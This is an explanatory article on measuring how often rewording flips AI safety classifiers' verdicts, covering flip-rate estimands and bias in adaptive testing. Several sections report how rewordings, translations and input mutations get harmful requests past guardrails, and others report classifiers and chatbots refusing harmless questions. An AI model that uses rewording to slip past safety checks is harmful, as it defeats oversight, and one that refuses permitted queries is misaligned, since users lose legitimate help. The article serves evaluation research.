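# Fixing rephrasing transformations in advance when testing safety classifiers

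## Safety classifiers and tests that rephrase their inputs

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text for harmfulness and flags it when the score crosses a fixed threshold. Developers also call it a guard model or a safety filter. It usually runs alongside a large language model (the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies) and checks the user's message, the model's reply, or both. Depending on the product, a flag may block the reply, alert a human moderator, or switch the user to a less capable model.

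A common way to test a safety classifier is to reword texts without changing their meaning and count how often the verdict changes. The less often it changes, the more the classifier is presumably responding to a text's meaning rather than its particular words. Whether this inference is sound depends a good deal on how the tester obtained the rewordings.

### From text to verdict

OpenAI's free moderation service gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as violence or self-harm. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category. The service also returns an overall "flagged" field, which is either true or false. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block, so two companies can use the same classifier and reach different verdicts on the same sentence.

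The score often comes from a language model prompted with a yes-or-no question. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes this method for a family of guard models from IBM. The model reads the text along with an instruction, and its first word of output should be "Yes" if there is a risk and "No" if there isn't. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Granite Guardian takes the most probable candidates and adds up the probabilities of those that contain "Yes" in any spelling to get the unsafe score. It does the same for "No" to get the safe score. This calculation doesn't separate the meaning of a text from its wording, so a synonym can shift the probabilities a little or a lot.

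Someone then has to choose the threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a project on guarding Bangla-language models, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. Its developers chose that value on a small development set to balance catching harmful prompts against false alarms. They also keep a second threshold, 0.35, for operators who want to catch more. A prompt that scores 0.40 is therefore refused at the second threshold but not at the first.

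### Missed harm and false flags

A classifier can go wrong by missing a harmful text or by flagging a harmless one. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), reports the share of harmful cases and the share of harmless cases that the service flags. It counts a case as flagged if the service recommends an action such as blocking or review by a moderator, but not if it only records the message.

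Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging text means it misses fewer harmful texts but flags more safe ones. In *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a help page about its testing site for developers, OpenAI accepts that some safe outputs will be flagged because the same caution lowers the risk of missing real harm. When harmful texts are rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. For example, if 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones.

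Safety classifiers can flag questions that look obviously harmless. A user of OpenAI's developer forum complained, in a post titled *False positive*, that the moderation service had flagged "Is elimination the easiest method here?", a question about solving equations, for self-harm and violence. In June 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, passed a user down to a weaker model over the question "What is protein?", according to the Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and updated the training data, and the new version blocked 85% fewer harmless queries than the first, according to *Fable 5*, a report by the Italian news site Punto Informatico. A test result therefore applies to the version of the classifier that was tested, which may soon be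 replaced.

Researchers have built collections of such harmless but alarming texts. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 clearly safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) or where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with the smallest possible edit, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". It was designed to test whether chatbots refuse too much, not to test classifiers. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the conversation), refused 38% of the safe questions outright. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words, a fault that classifiers can also have.

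### One test, step by step

A rephrasing test starts from a seed text, an original whose correct label is known. The tester applies a transformation, which is a rule or procedure for rephrasing the seed that is meant to keep its meaning and label. All the transformations used in one test form its transformation set. The tester then runs the seed and every rephrased version through the classifier and compares the verdicts. A flip occurs when the verdict on a rephrased version differs from the verdict on its seed.

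Here is a small example built on the *XSTest* phrase. The scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.50.

| Transformation | Text | Score | Verdict | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed text) | How do I kill a Python process? | 0.34 | Not flagged | – |
| Swap the verb for a synonym | How do I terminate a Python process? | 0.11 | Not flagged | No |
| State a need, then ask | I need to kill a Python process. What do I type? | 0.47 | Not flagged | No |
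| Make it informal | python process won't die, how do i kill it?? | 0.58 | Flagged | Yes |

One of the three rephrasings caused a flip. The synonym moved the score by 0.23, nearly as far as the informal version did, but away from the threshold, so it did not count as a flip. With a threshold of 0.45, the same scores would give two flips. Real scores can change more than this. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) show a guard model that scored one polite refusal 0.98 and a reworded one 0.41, where a high score means safe.

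In the table, the flip goes from a right verdict to a wrong one, but a flip can also correct a wrong verdict. It would have done so if the tester had started from the question about elimination, which the classifier wrongly flagged. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the classifier's input without rewording anything, and on safe queries the verdict flipped in about 14% of cases. Only a third of those flips went from right to wrong.

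A flip is evidence of inconsistency, which is different from error. For example, a classifier that flags every text never flips, but it is useless. The flip rate can be calculated per pair of texts or per seed text, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

### What happens with real classifiers

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) examined five classifiers in production use: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. It ran paraphrases of 150 benign texts through each classifier. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the benign paraphrases.

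That is an enormous spread in the rate of false flags. The rate counts every flagged paraphrase, whether or not the classifier had already flagged the original, so it doesn't measure flips. It also doesn't predict how often false flags would occur in everyday traffic, because the 150 texts came from two collections designed to be hard, *XSTest* and a subset of *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). *OR-Bench* used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still look bad, and a panel of three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The hard subset holds about 1,000 prompts that passed the vote but that at least three of the largest or newest chatbots refused.

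Selecting prompts that chatbots refused probably gave the hard subset more than its share of toxic prompts. The panel was imperfect, and Cui and colleagues work through an example in which 1.8% of the prompts that pass are toxic. Chatbots presumably refuse those more often than the rest. A few of the "false" flags in Punjabi's audit may therefore have been correct. This could matter a little at the 5% end of the range, but it makes no real difference to a classifier that flags 92%.

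Another of Punjabi's results is more relevant to rephrasing tests. If wording makes no systematic difference to a classifier, then when a text and its paraphrases are ranked by score, the text should be equally likely to have any rank. For all five classifiers the ranks were clearly uneven, which means that harmless texts that were supposed to mean the same thing got systematically different scores. The usual measure of this unevenness is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, with confidence intervals that excluded zero in every case.

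Punjabi also tried replacing the single default threshold with one calculated for each prompt from paraphrases. This lowered the false-flag rate to between 11% and 23%, but detection on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for attempts to talk a model past its safety training, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers caught only 10–14%, hardly more than the rate at which the classifiers still flagged harmless text under the new thresholds.

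Like Punjabi, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) found that classifiers are sensitive to changes in their inputs. They tested fifteen guardrail models in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, and simple changes to the input were enough to evade most of them.

### Two testers

Because classifiers react to wording, a tester who wants flips can usually find some. Suppose Ruth and Omar test the same classifier on the same seed text, the question about the Python process.

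Ruth writes twelve rephrasings before she sends the classifier anything. She then runs all twelve and reports that two of the twelve flipped the verdict.

Omar writes four rephrasings and runs them through the classifier. The informal one flips the verdict. He writes four more in the same informal style, and two of those flip it, both containing the word "die". His last four all contain "die", and all four flip it. He reports seven flips out of twelve.

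Ruth's and Omar's results are both real, and anyone with access to the classifier could reproduce Omar's seven flips. But his figure is three and a half times hers, even though they tested the same classifier. Unlike Ruth, Omar used the verdicts on his early rephrasings to choose the later ones. A choice about a test is adaptive if it depends on outputs of the classifier being tested. Omar made two such choices, when he turned to informal wording and when he settled on "die". Ruth's test is non-adaptive because none of its transformations depends on the classifier's outputs.

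A test is adaptive if its rephrasings depend on what the tester has learned from the classifier's verdicts, regardless of when they were written or whether the tester was honest. Suppose Ruth had spent the previous week trying out the same classifier and remembered that slang causes it to make mistakes. Her twelve rephrasings would then be adaptive, even though she wrote them in one sitting and ran them in one batch. Someone who writes a few rephrasings a day for a month, and doesn't look at any verdicts until the end, is still running a non-adaptive test.

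Rephrasings aren't the only thing a tester can choose after seeing the results. Omar could have dropped a seed text that never flipped, moved the threshold, or stopped as soon as the count looked impressive. He could also have thrown out some rephrasings at the end because he decided they didn't quite mean the same as the original. That last choice is especially hard to guard against, because there may be a good reason for it, and the tester may not notice that he is scrutinizing the rephrasings that gave awkward results more closely than the others.

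The hard subset of *OR-Bench* is a borderline case. Its compilers selected prompts because chatbots had refused them, but they did not use the five classifiers that Punjabi later audited. By the definition above, the choice of seed texts was not adaptive to those five, but it still tilted the sample towards texts that similar systems get wrong.

For an engineer who has to fix the classifier, Omar's seven flips are more useful than Ruth's two, because they point to a particular word and a particular style. They also prove that the classifier has a weak spot. But his "seven out of twelve" isn't comparable with Ruth's "two out of twelve", or with a figure for another classifier, because he could see earlier flips while choosing his rephrasings.

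## What number a rephrasing test estimates

Ruth could report her two flips out of twelve as 17%, the share of her pairs that flipped. She could also report 100%, because she had only one seed text and at least one rephrasing flipped it. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which. Statisticians call the exact quantity a researcher is trying to estimate the estimand, and a rephrasing test has at least three possible estimands.

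### Three rates from the same flips

Suppose a tester applies each of *K* transformations to each of *n* seed texts. The results form a grid with one row per seed and one column per transformation. Let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if transformation *j* flips the verdict on seed *i*, and 0 otherwise.

The mean flip rate is the share of all cells in the grid that contain a flip:

$$M = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}F_{ij}$$

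For the flip rate of the worst single transformation, the tester works out the share of flips in each column and takes the highest:

$$W = \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_{ij}$$

The any-flip rate is the share of rows that contain at least one flip:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ F_{ij}$$

These always come in the order $M \le W \le A$. The average column can't beat the highest column, and every seed that the worst transformation flips is also a row with a flip in it. The any-flip rate can't exceed *K* times the mean flip rate either, a limit it reaches only when no seed flips twice. Within those bounds the rates can lie far apart. Here are three invented classifiers, each with 15 flips in a test of 100 seeds and five transformations:

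| Where the 15 flips fall | Mean flip rate | Worst single transformation | Any-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same three seeds, under all five transformations | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| On fifteen different seeds, three under each transformation | 3% | 3% | 15% |
| On fifteen different seeds, all under one transformation | 3% | 15% | 15% |

An engineer would treat these classifiers differently. If most flips occur on three seeds, the problem is probably that those three texts are awkward. If most occur under one transformation, the classifier probably can't handle some style of writing, and more training data in that style might help. If the flips are scattered over the whole grid, the engineer has much less information about what to fix.

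All three rates also depend on the seeds, and will be higher in a test with many borderline seeds than in one with few. Pinneri and Louizos measured flip rates below 1% for texts that guard models scored as confidently safe, and between 24% and 83% for texts with middling scores.

### Which way the verdict moves

A flip towards "harmless" means that the classifier flagged the seed but not the rephrased version. A flip towards "harmful" is the reverse. If the seed really is harmful, a flip towards "harmless" lets it through. If the seed is innocent, a flip towards "harmful" gives some user a pointless refusal. The costs are so different that each direction needs its own rate, and its own denominator too, because only a flagged seed can flip towards "harmless":

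$$M_{\to\text{harmless}} = \frac{\text{pairs with a flagged seed and an unflagged rephrasing}}{\text{all pairs with a flagged seed}}$$

The rate towards "harmful" is defined the same way, with "flagged" and "unflagged" swapped. The choice of denominator can change the result a lot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a flagged seed, and 20 of those 100 flip while nothing else does. The mean flip rate over all pairs is 2%, but rephrasing got the text past the classifier in 20% of the pairs with a flagged seed.

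The direction of flips can also explain results that look contradictory when a tester records only whether each flip was a correction or a mistake. When *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* added retrieved documents, two-thirds of the flips on safe queries were corrections, but 72% of those on harmful queries were mistakes. Corrections on safe queries and mistakes on harmful ones are both flips towards "safe", so about 70% of flips went that way in each case. The paper suggests that harmless encyclopedia text pushes the verdict towards "safe" whatever the query.

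Comparing only accuracy before and after rephrasing can miss flips entirely, because flips in opposite directions cancel. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this with question-answering language models, which aren't classifiers but pose the same counting problem. The study gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question and graded every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. For one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, on the TruthfulQA question set, the result depended on what was counted. Accuracy on the original wordings and accuracy by majority vote across the wordings were identical, but the majority grade differed from the original grade on 23% of the questions. Some of those changes were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which can't affect accuracy, and the others cancelled out. The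 any-flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model earned at least two different grades across all the wordings, was 39%.

### The size of the set

The any-flip rate grows with the number of transformations. If each transformation flips a share *p* of the seeds, independently of the others, then

$$A = 1-(1-p)^{K}$$

With *p* at 3%, the same classifier has an any-flip rate of 14% under five transformations and 46% under twenty, while its mean flip rate is 3% in both tests. An any-flip rate of 14% could come from five transformations that each flip 3% of seeds, or from twenty that each flip 0.75%, a quarter as many. Readers therefore need to know the transformation set to interpret an any-flip rate.

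Real flips are not independent. Some seeds lie so close to the threshold that almost any rewording flips them, so the any-flip rate usually climbs more slowly than the formula predicts, though adding a transformation can never lower it. Faghih and colleagues call their measurements conservative lower bounds because a finite set of paraphrases can't cover everything users might write. This is right for the any-flip rate and for the worst single transformation, but not for the mean flip rate, which falls if the added transformations are mild.

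An any-flip rate is easier to interpret if every seed has the same number of rephrasings, because a seed with more rephrasings has more chances to change its grade. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that failed an automatic check on meaning, so some questions kept more paraphrases than others (the average was 8.4 for one set of school mathematics problems).

### Five wordings of 370 requests

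In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart these rates can be in practice. They tested language models' responses rather than classifiers' verdicts, so a failure in their study is a response with usable harmful content. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and prepared five forms of each: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They wrote all the forms in advance and sent identical strings to five models. They used Claude, another company's model, to judge every response. On a sample of 185 responses, its judgments of harm agreed well with a human annotator's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement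 expected by chance).

To compare each rewording with the original, Zhou and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes measured twice on the same items. Seeds with the same outcome both times drop out of the calculation. That leaves *b* seeds that became unsafe and *c* seeds that became safe. If the rewording makes no difference to the overall failure rate, each of these seeds was as likely to move one way as the other, like a tossed coin. The exact version of the test gives the probability that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the seeds did:

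$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

(If *b* and *c* are equal, the sum exceeds 1 and *p* is set to 1.) When GPT-4o-mini received the Chinese translations, 24 seeds became unsafe and 2 became safe. A set of 26 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about once in 100,000 attempts. The exact test tends to be conservative, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a "mid-p" variant that gives half weight to the probability of the observed split. Using it would not change the conclusion here, but it might change a borderline one.

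Testing four rewordings on five models makes twenty tests. If no rewording had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one *p*-value fell below 0.05. Zhou and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm across the twenty tests to 5%. *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* describes the steps. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If it is below that limit, it counts as significant, and the researcher compares the next with 0.05/19, the one after with 0.05/18, and so on. The procedure stops at the first *p*-value that misses its limit, and neither that test nor any of the remaining ones count as significant.

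Six of the twenty comparisons showed a significant change in failure rate. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini on Chinese translations, from 7.6% to 13.5%. The other five were decreases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 failed on 18.9% of the original requests but only 6.8% of the indirect questions. Part of that drop is probably spurious, because the judge rated only 82% of the indirect questions as keeping the original harmful intent.

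The other fourteen rewordings may still have had an effect. In the median test only 26 seeds changed outcome, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that a test of that size reliably detects only a split of about 78 to 22 or more uneven. In addition, McNemar's test measures only whether the changes lean in one direction. If 30 seeds became unsafe and 30 became safe, *p* would be 1, even though 16% of the seeds had changed.

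The picture is different when a seed counts as unsafe if any of the five forms produced a harmful response. Zhou and colleagues call this the union:

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | Union of all five forms | Safe on the original, unsafe on a rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
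| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

The last column is a one-directional any-flip rate, the share of all 370 seeds that were safe in the original wording but unsafe in at least one rewording. Gemini 2.5 Pro is unusual because every rewording lowered its failure rate, yet 13% of the seeds flipped from safe to unsafe in at least one of them. A tester who looked at one transformation at a time would call the original wording the most dangerous.

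The union exceeds the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points, and the confidence intervals for all five gaps exclude zero. They do so easily because the union contains every failure of the worst form, so the gap can't be negative, and a handful of extra seeds is enough to keep an interval above zero. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. The union adds about 12 seeds for GPT-4o-mini and about 48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

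#### The noise floor

Some of those extra failures could be chance. A language model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Each rewording is a new run, so counting a seed as a failure if any of its five runs fails also picks up random failures. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of each seed five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and counted the seeds that went from safe to unsafe. This count is a noise floor, the number of flips to expect from repetition alone. It was 0 of 370 for both models (upper confidence limit 1%), although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording.

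This is strong evidence that the new failures of those two models came from the rewordings. The other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gap is largest, have no measured floor. Zhou and colleagues also argue that drawing several times can't explain the effect, because independent draws at the observed failure rates would have produced unions of 26–58%, well above the 12–28% they found. This argument is weaker than the evidence from the repeated runs, because if some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer, random failures would also bunch on the same seeds and keep the union low.

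The same check is easy to run on a classifier. The tester sends each unaltered seed as many times as there are transformations and counts the changes in verdict. An any-flip rate measured over twenty transformations needs a noise floor measured over twenty repeats, because a verdict is less likely to flip by chance in only five.

#### Harmless requests, and the limits of the study

As a control, Zhou and colleagues put the 250 safe questions of *XSTest* through the same rewordings. Between 6% and 18% of the questions were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one rewording. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these new refusals were more common than new harmful answers. Rewording therefore seems to affect the models' behaviour in general, not only in ways that weaken safety. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the harmful and harmless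 requests cover different topics.

The paper lists other limits. One annotator supplied all the human labels, and the model that judged the responses also judged whether the rewordings kept their intent. Dropping the rewordings that failed this check barely changes the unions (Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls from 27.8% to 25.9%), but the model could have made mistakes in both tasks. The study covers only English and Chinese, single messages and temperature 0. Responses stopped at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so some may have ended before they became harmful.

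The most important limit on what this test estimates is its set of five forms. Three of the four rewordings came from the same machine-translation tools, and Zhou and colleagues say the five forms are not a sample from any defined population. Testing one form picked at random finds on average 53% of the failures found by testing all five, and testing three finds 85%. They recommend planning for roughly three forms, but the 85% is a share of what these five found. If they had written twenty forms, three of them would probably have found a smaller share of a larger total.

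### The gap between the best and the mean

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, look at the same problem from the attacker's side. Methods for getting harmful answers out of a chatbot usually have several possible configurations, and researchers tend to publish the success rate of the best one. Maple and colleagues propose a measure of how far that headline lies from typical performance:

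$$\frac{\text{best}-\text{mean}}{\text{best}}$$

The measure is 0 if all configurations do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. In one example, the best of nine configurations succeeded on 69% of 100 prompts and the mean was 39.7%, which gives 0.425. For 88% of the prompts, at least one configuration succeeded.

The 88% in the example covers only three of the nine configurations. Those three have a mean of 59%, and using that mean lowers the measure from 0.425 to 0.145. The best configuration is the same in both calculations, and only the other configurations in the average differ. Like the any-flip rate, the measure means little without a list of what went into it.

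For a rephrasing test, the measure is $(W-M)/W$. It equals 0.8 for the invented classifier whose flips all fall under one transformation, and 0 for the other two. Those two could have any-flip rates of 3% and 15% and still get the same value, so the any-flip rate has to be reported as well, as Maple and colleagues recommend.

### Choosing a set to fit the estimand

If a company wants to know how often its customers' choice of words changes the classifier's verdict, the estimand is the mean flip rate over the ways those customers write. The transformation set should sample those ways of writing in roughly their real proportions. If a quarter of the set is in legal English and the customers don't write that way, a quarter of the average comes from wording they don't use.

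If the company wants to know which kind of rewording to train against next, it needs the flip rate of the worst single transformation. The test set no longer has to match how often each kind of rewording occurs in real use. It should contain a modest number of clearly different transformations, each applied to many seeds, because the highest of several noisy rates tends to overestimate the true rate.

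The any-flip rate is suited to cases where the concern is that someone whose request was blocked will reword it and try again. The rate depends on how many transformations are used, so an estimate for five attempts needs five transformations per seed, as varied as the attempts would be. Using twenty would give an estimate for someone who tries twenty times.

*State of What Art?* (2024) makes a similar case about the instructions that testers give to language models. A developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product can search for the best one, so the maximum score is the relevant one. Someone presenting a new model to the public should report the average over many instructions. The choice between these scores can change how models rank. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first at 0.74 when each was scored on its best instruction, but their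 averages were 0.17 and 0.15.

A tester who runs twenty transformations and chooses which rate to report after seeing the results could correctly calculate either 3% or 46% for the same classifier. To prevent this, the tester has to specify the rate, the direction of the flips and the kind of seed text before choosing any transformations. For an any-flip rate, the tester also has to specify the number of attempts beforehand.

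## How choosing transformations after seeing results biases the estimate

The classifier changed its verdict in seven of Omar's twelve cases, or 58%. If he published that figure, readers would take it to mean that rewording in general changes this classifier's verdict more than half the time. The argument against the figure has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A published flip rate is a claim about some kind of rephrasing, such as the ways ordinary customers might word a request, and not just about the few rephrasings in the test.
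2. The average over the rephrasings in the test is an unbiased estimate of the rate for the whole kind (right on average, if one repeated the test many times) only if a rephrasing's chance of getting into the test is unrelated to whether it flips the verdict.
3. A tester who chooses rephrasings after seeing the classifier's outputs makes the two related.
4. The published rate is therefore biased, usually towards what the tester hoped or expected to find.

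Omar could reject the first premise and limit his claim to his twelve texts. That would be consistent, but the percentage would then be no use to a company whose customers will write other texts.

The second premise is arithmetic. Suppose the kind contains *N* possible transformations, and transformation *j* would flip a share $f_j$ of all the seed texts the tester cares about. The rate for the whole kind is the average, $\bar f$. On a sample of seeds, transformation *j* shows a rate of $f_j + e_j$ instead, where $e_j$ is the luck of the sample and averages zero. The tester ends up with *K* transformations. Let $I_j$ be 1 if transformation *j* is among them and 0 if it isn't, and let $q_j$ be the probability that it is. The expected error of the reported average is then

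$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported rate}]-\bar f=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q,f)}{\bar q}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[I_j e_j]$$

The covariance is positive if transformations with high true rates are more likely to be included. The test then measures a different quantity from the one in the report, which is a changed estimand. The sum is positive if some transformations are included because a lucky sample of seeds made them look effective, which is selection on noise. The usual correction for selection on noise does not fix a changed estimand.

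Ruth wrote all her rephrasings in advance, so her choices couldn't depend on luck she hadn't seen, and the sum is zero. Her covariance may still not be zero, for example if she prefers polite wording and this classifier happens to handle it well. A non-adaptive test can therefore still be unrepresentative, but not because the verdicts influenced the choice of rephrasings.

### Selection on noise

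Suppose a tester tries twenty transformations on 100 seed texts each, and every transformation has a true flip rate of 10%. The observed rates will still differ by chance, each with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/100}$, or 3 percentage points.

On average, the highest of twenty independent, normally distributed readings lies 1.87 standard errors above the true value, and the lowest lies equally far below. The highest observed rate therefore averages about 15.6% and the lowest about 4.4%. (Flip counts are slightly skewed, so an exact calculation gives 15.9% and 4.8%.) A critic who publishes the result for the most effective transformation would report a rate more than three times that of a salesman who publishes the result for the mildest, though the difference is due only to chance. Averaging several of the highest rates removes less of the bias than one might expect, since the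 top five of the twenty still average about 13.6%.

These figures assume that the twenty errors are independent. They probably aren't if all the transformations run on the same 100 seeds, because a sample with many borderline seeds raises every rate at once. Correlated errors reduce the expected gap between the highest rate and the average. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the highest rate averages about 14.0%.

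The tester can remove this bias by running the selected transformation on new seeds. On 100 new seeds, its expected rate is 10%, because the luck that got it selected doesn't carry over. A larger sample also reduces the bias. With 10,000 seeds, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the highest of the twenty rates averages only 10.6%.

### A changed estimand

Now suppose the twenty transformations really do differ. Ten flip 5% of verdicts and ten flip 15%, so the full set averages 10%. The tester uses 1,000 seeds, which reduces the standard errors to about 1 point, and keeps the ten transformations with the highest rates. These will almost certainly be the ten that flip 15%, so the tester reports 15%.

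Running the same ten transformations on fresh seeds gives 15% again, however many seeds are used, because the bias doesn't depend on the number of seeds. In the formula, $q_j$ is 1 for the effective transformations and 0 for the mild ones, and the covariance is 0.025. Dividing that by the average $q$ of 0.5 gives a bias of 5 points.

| | All twenty truly flip 10%; tester keeps the highest | Half flip 5%, half 15%; tester keeps the top ten |
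|---|---|---|
| Rate on the original seeds | 15.6% | 15% |
| Same transformations, fresh seeds | 10% | 15% |
| New transformations from the same source, chosen blind | 10% | 10% |
| True average of the full set | 10% | 10% |

I would worry more about the right-hand column, if only because replication makes it look sound.

A second laboratory that reruns the ten surviving transformations on its own seeds will get 15%. This confirms that those ten transformations flip 15% of verdicts but not that rewording in general does, though the laboratory may believe that it has confirmed the original report. To measure the general rate, it would need new transformations from the same source as the original twenty, chosen before anyone saw a verdict on them.

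Most adaptive tests probably suffer from both failures. Testing on fresh seeds then removes only part of the bias, and the lower rate is easy to mistake for the true one.

### Rewriting one text until it flips

Many testers reword a seed, check the verdict, and reword again until the verdict flips or they give up, rather than applying the same list of transformations to every seed. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a flip, the chance of at least one flip in twenty attempts is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

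A tester who shows only the last rewording of each text can report that 64% of texts flipped when reworded. A reader who assumes one rewording per text will think the classifier is almost thirteen times as fragile as it is.

The 64% figure is correct as an any-flip rate for twenty attempts. Ruth would get the same figure if she wrote twenty rewordings of every text in advance. The error comes from leaving out the failed attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the same point about published success rates for attacks on chatbots: a prompt with a 1% chance of working on each attempt will work at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, even though the attack is no better.

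Reporting every attempt corrects the estimate if all seeds are equally easy to flip. The tester averages 12.8 attempts and 0.64 flips per text, which again gives 5%. If some seeds are easier to flip than others, the estimate can be biased even when every attempt is reported. Suppose half the seeds flip on 1% of attempts and half on 9%, so that the mean is still 5%. Because the tester stops at the first flip, the harder seeds take 18.2 attempts each on average and the easier ones only 9.4. Total flips divided by total attempts is then 3.7%. The tester was looking for flips but underestimated the flip rate, so the bias doesn't always favor the result the tester wanted.

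All this assumes that the tester learns nothing between attempts. If he learns enough from each failure to raise the chance of a flip by one percentage point, from 5% on the first attempt to 24% on the twentieth, he will flip 96% of the texts. That figure depends on the tester's skill at searching as much as on the classifier.

### How large the error can get

Adaptive data analysis is a mathematical theory of selection on noise. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analyst who has *n* random samples from a population and asks a series of questions about it. Each question is a function that assigns every sample a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know the function's average over the population. In a rephrasing test, the samples are seed texts, and each question is whether a given transformation flips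 the classifier's decision on a text (1) or doesn't (0).

For an analyst who answers each of *k* questions with the plain average over the samples, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, put the worst-case errors side by side:

$$\text{fixed in advance: } \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{chosen adaptively: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

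With 1,000 seeds and 100 transformations, the expressions come to 0.07 and 0.32. Both leave out constant factors, so they show how the error grows but don't predict errors of 7 and 32 percentage points. To keep the worst-case error the same when going from 100 transformations to 200, a tester with a fixed list needs about 15% more seeds, while an adaptive tester needs twice as many.

#### Where the gap comes from

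For a fixed list, the logarithm comes from adding up small probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard inequality, with the constants included:

$$\Pr[\text{any of the } k \text{ estimates is off by more than } \varepsilon]\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Each estimate has a tiny chance of being badly wrong. The chance that at least one is badly wrong is no more than the sum of those chances. For 100 fixed transformations and 1,000 seeds, all the estimates are within 6.4 points of the truth with 95% confidence. For 10,000 transformations, the margin grows only to 8.0 points.

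An adaptive tester can't use this inequality with *k* = 100, even if he runs exactly 100 transformations. Suppose he uses one yes-or-no fact about each result, such as whether it beat his previous best, to choose the next transformation. His second transformation is one of two possibilities, his third one of four, and his hundredth one of $2^{99}$. Which ones he runs depends on the seeds he drew, so a guarantee has to cover every transformation he could have run, about $10^{30}$ in all. Putting that number into the inequality widens the margin from 6.4 points to 19. The logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to *k*, so *k* replaces log *k* under the square root. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls this an adaptive tree argument.

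The tree gives only an upper limit, and one might suspect that no analyst ever comes near it. Dwork and colleagues show in an appendix how easily it can happen. Their analyst has *n* samples with *d* attributes each, and every attribute is pure noise with a true mean of zero. She checks whether each attribute's average in her sample is slightly above or slightly below zero. She then builds one combined score, giving every attribute a plus or a minus sign to match. Each sign turns a small random error into a small gain, and since all the gains now point the same way, they add up. The true mean of the combined score is zero, but in her sample it averages

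$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

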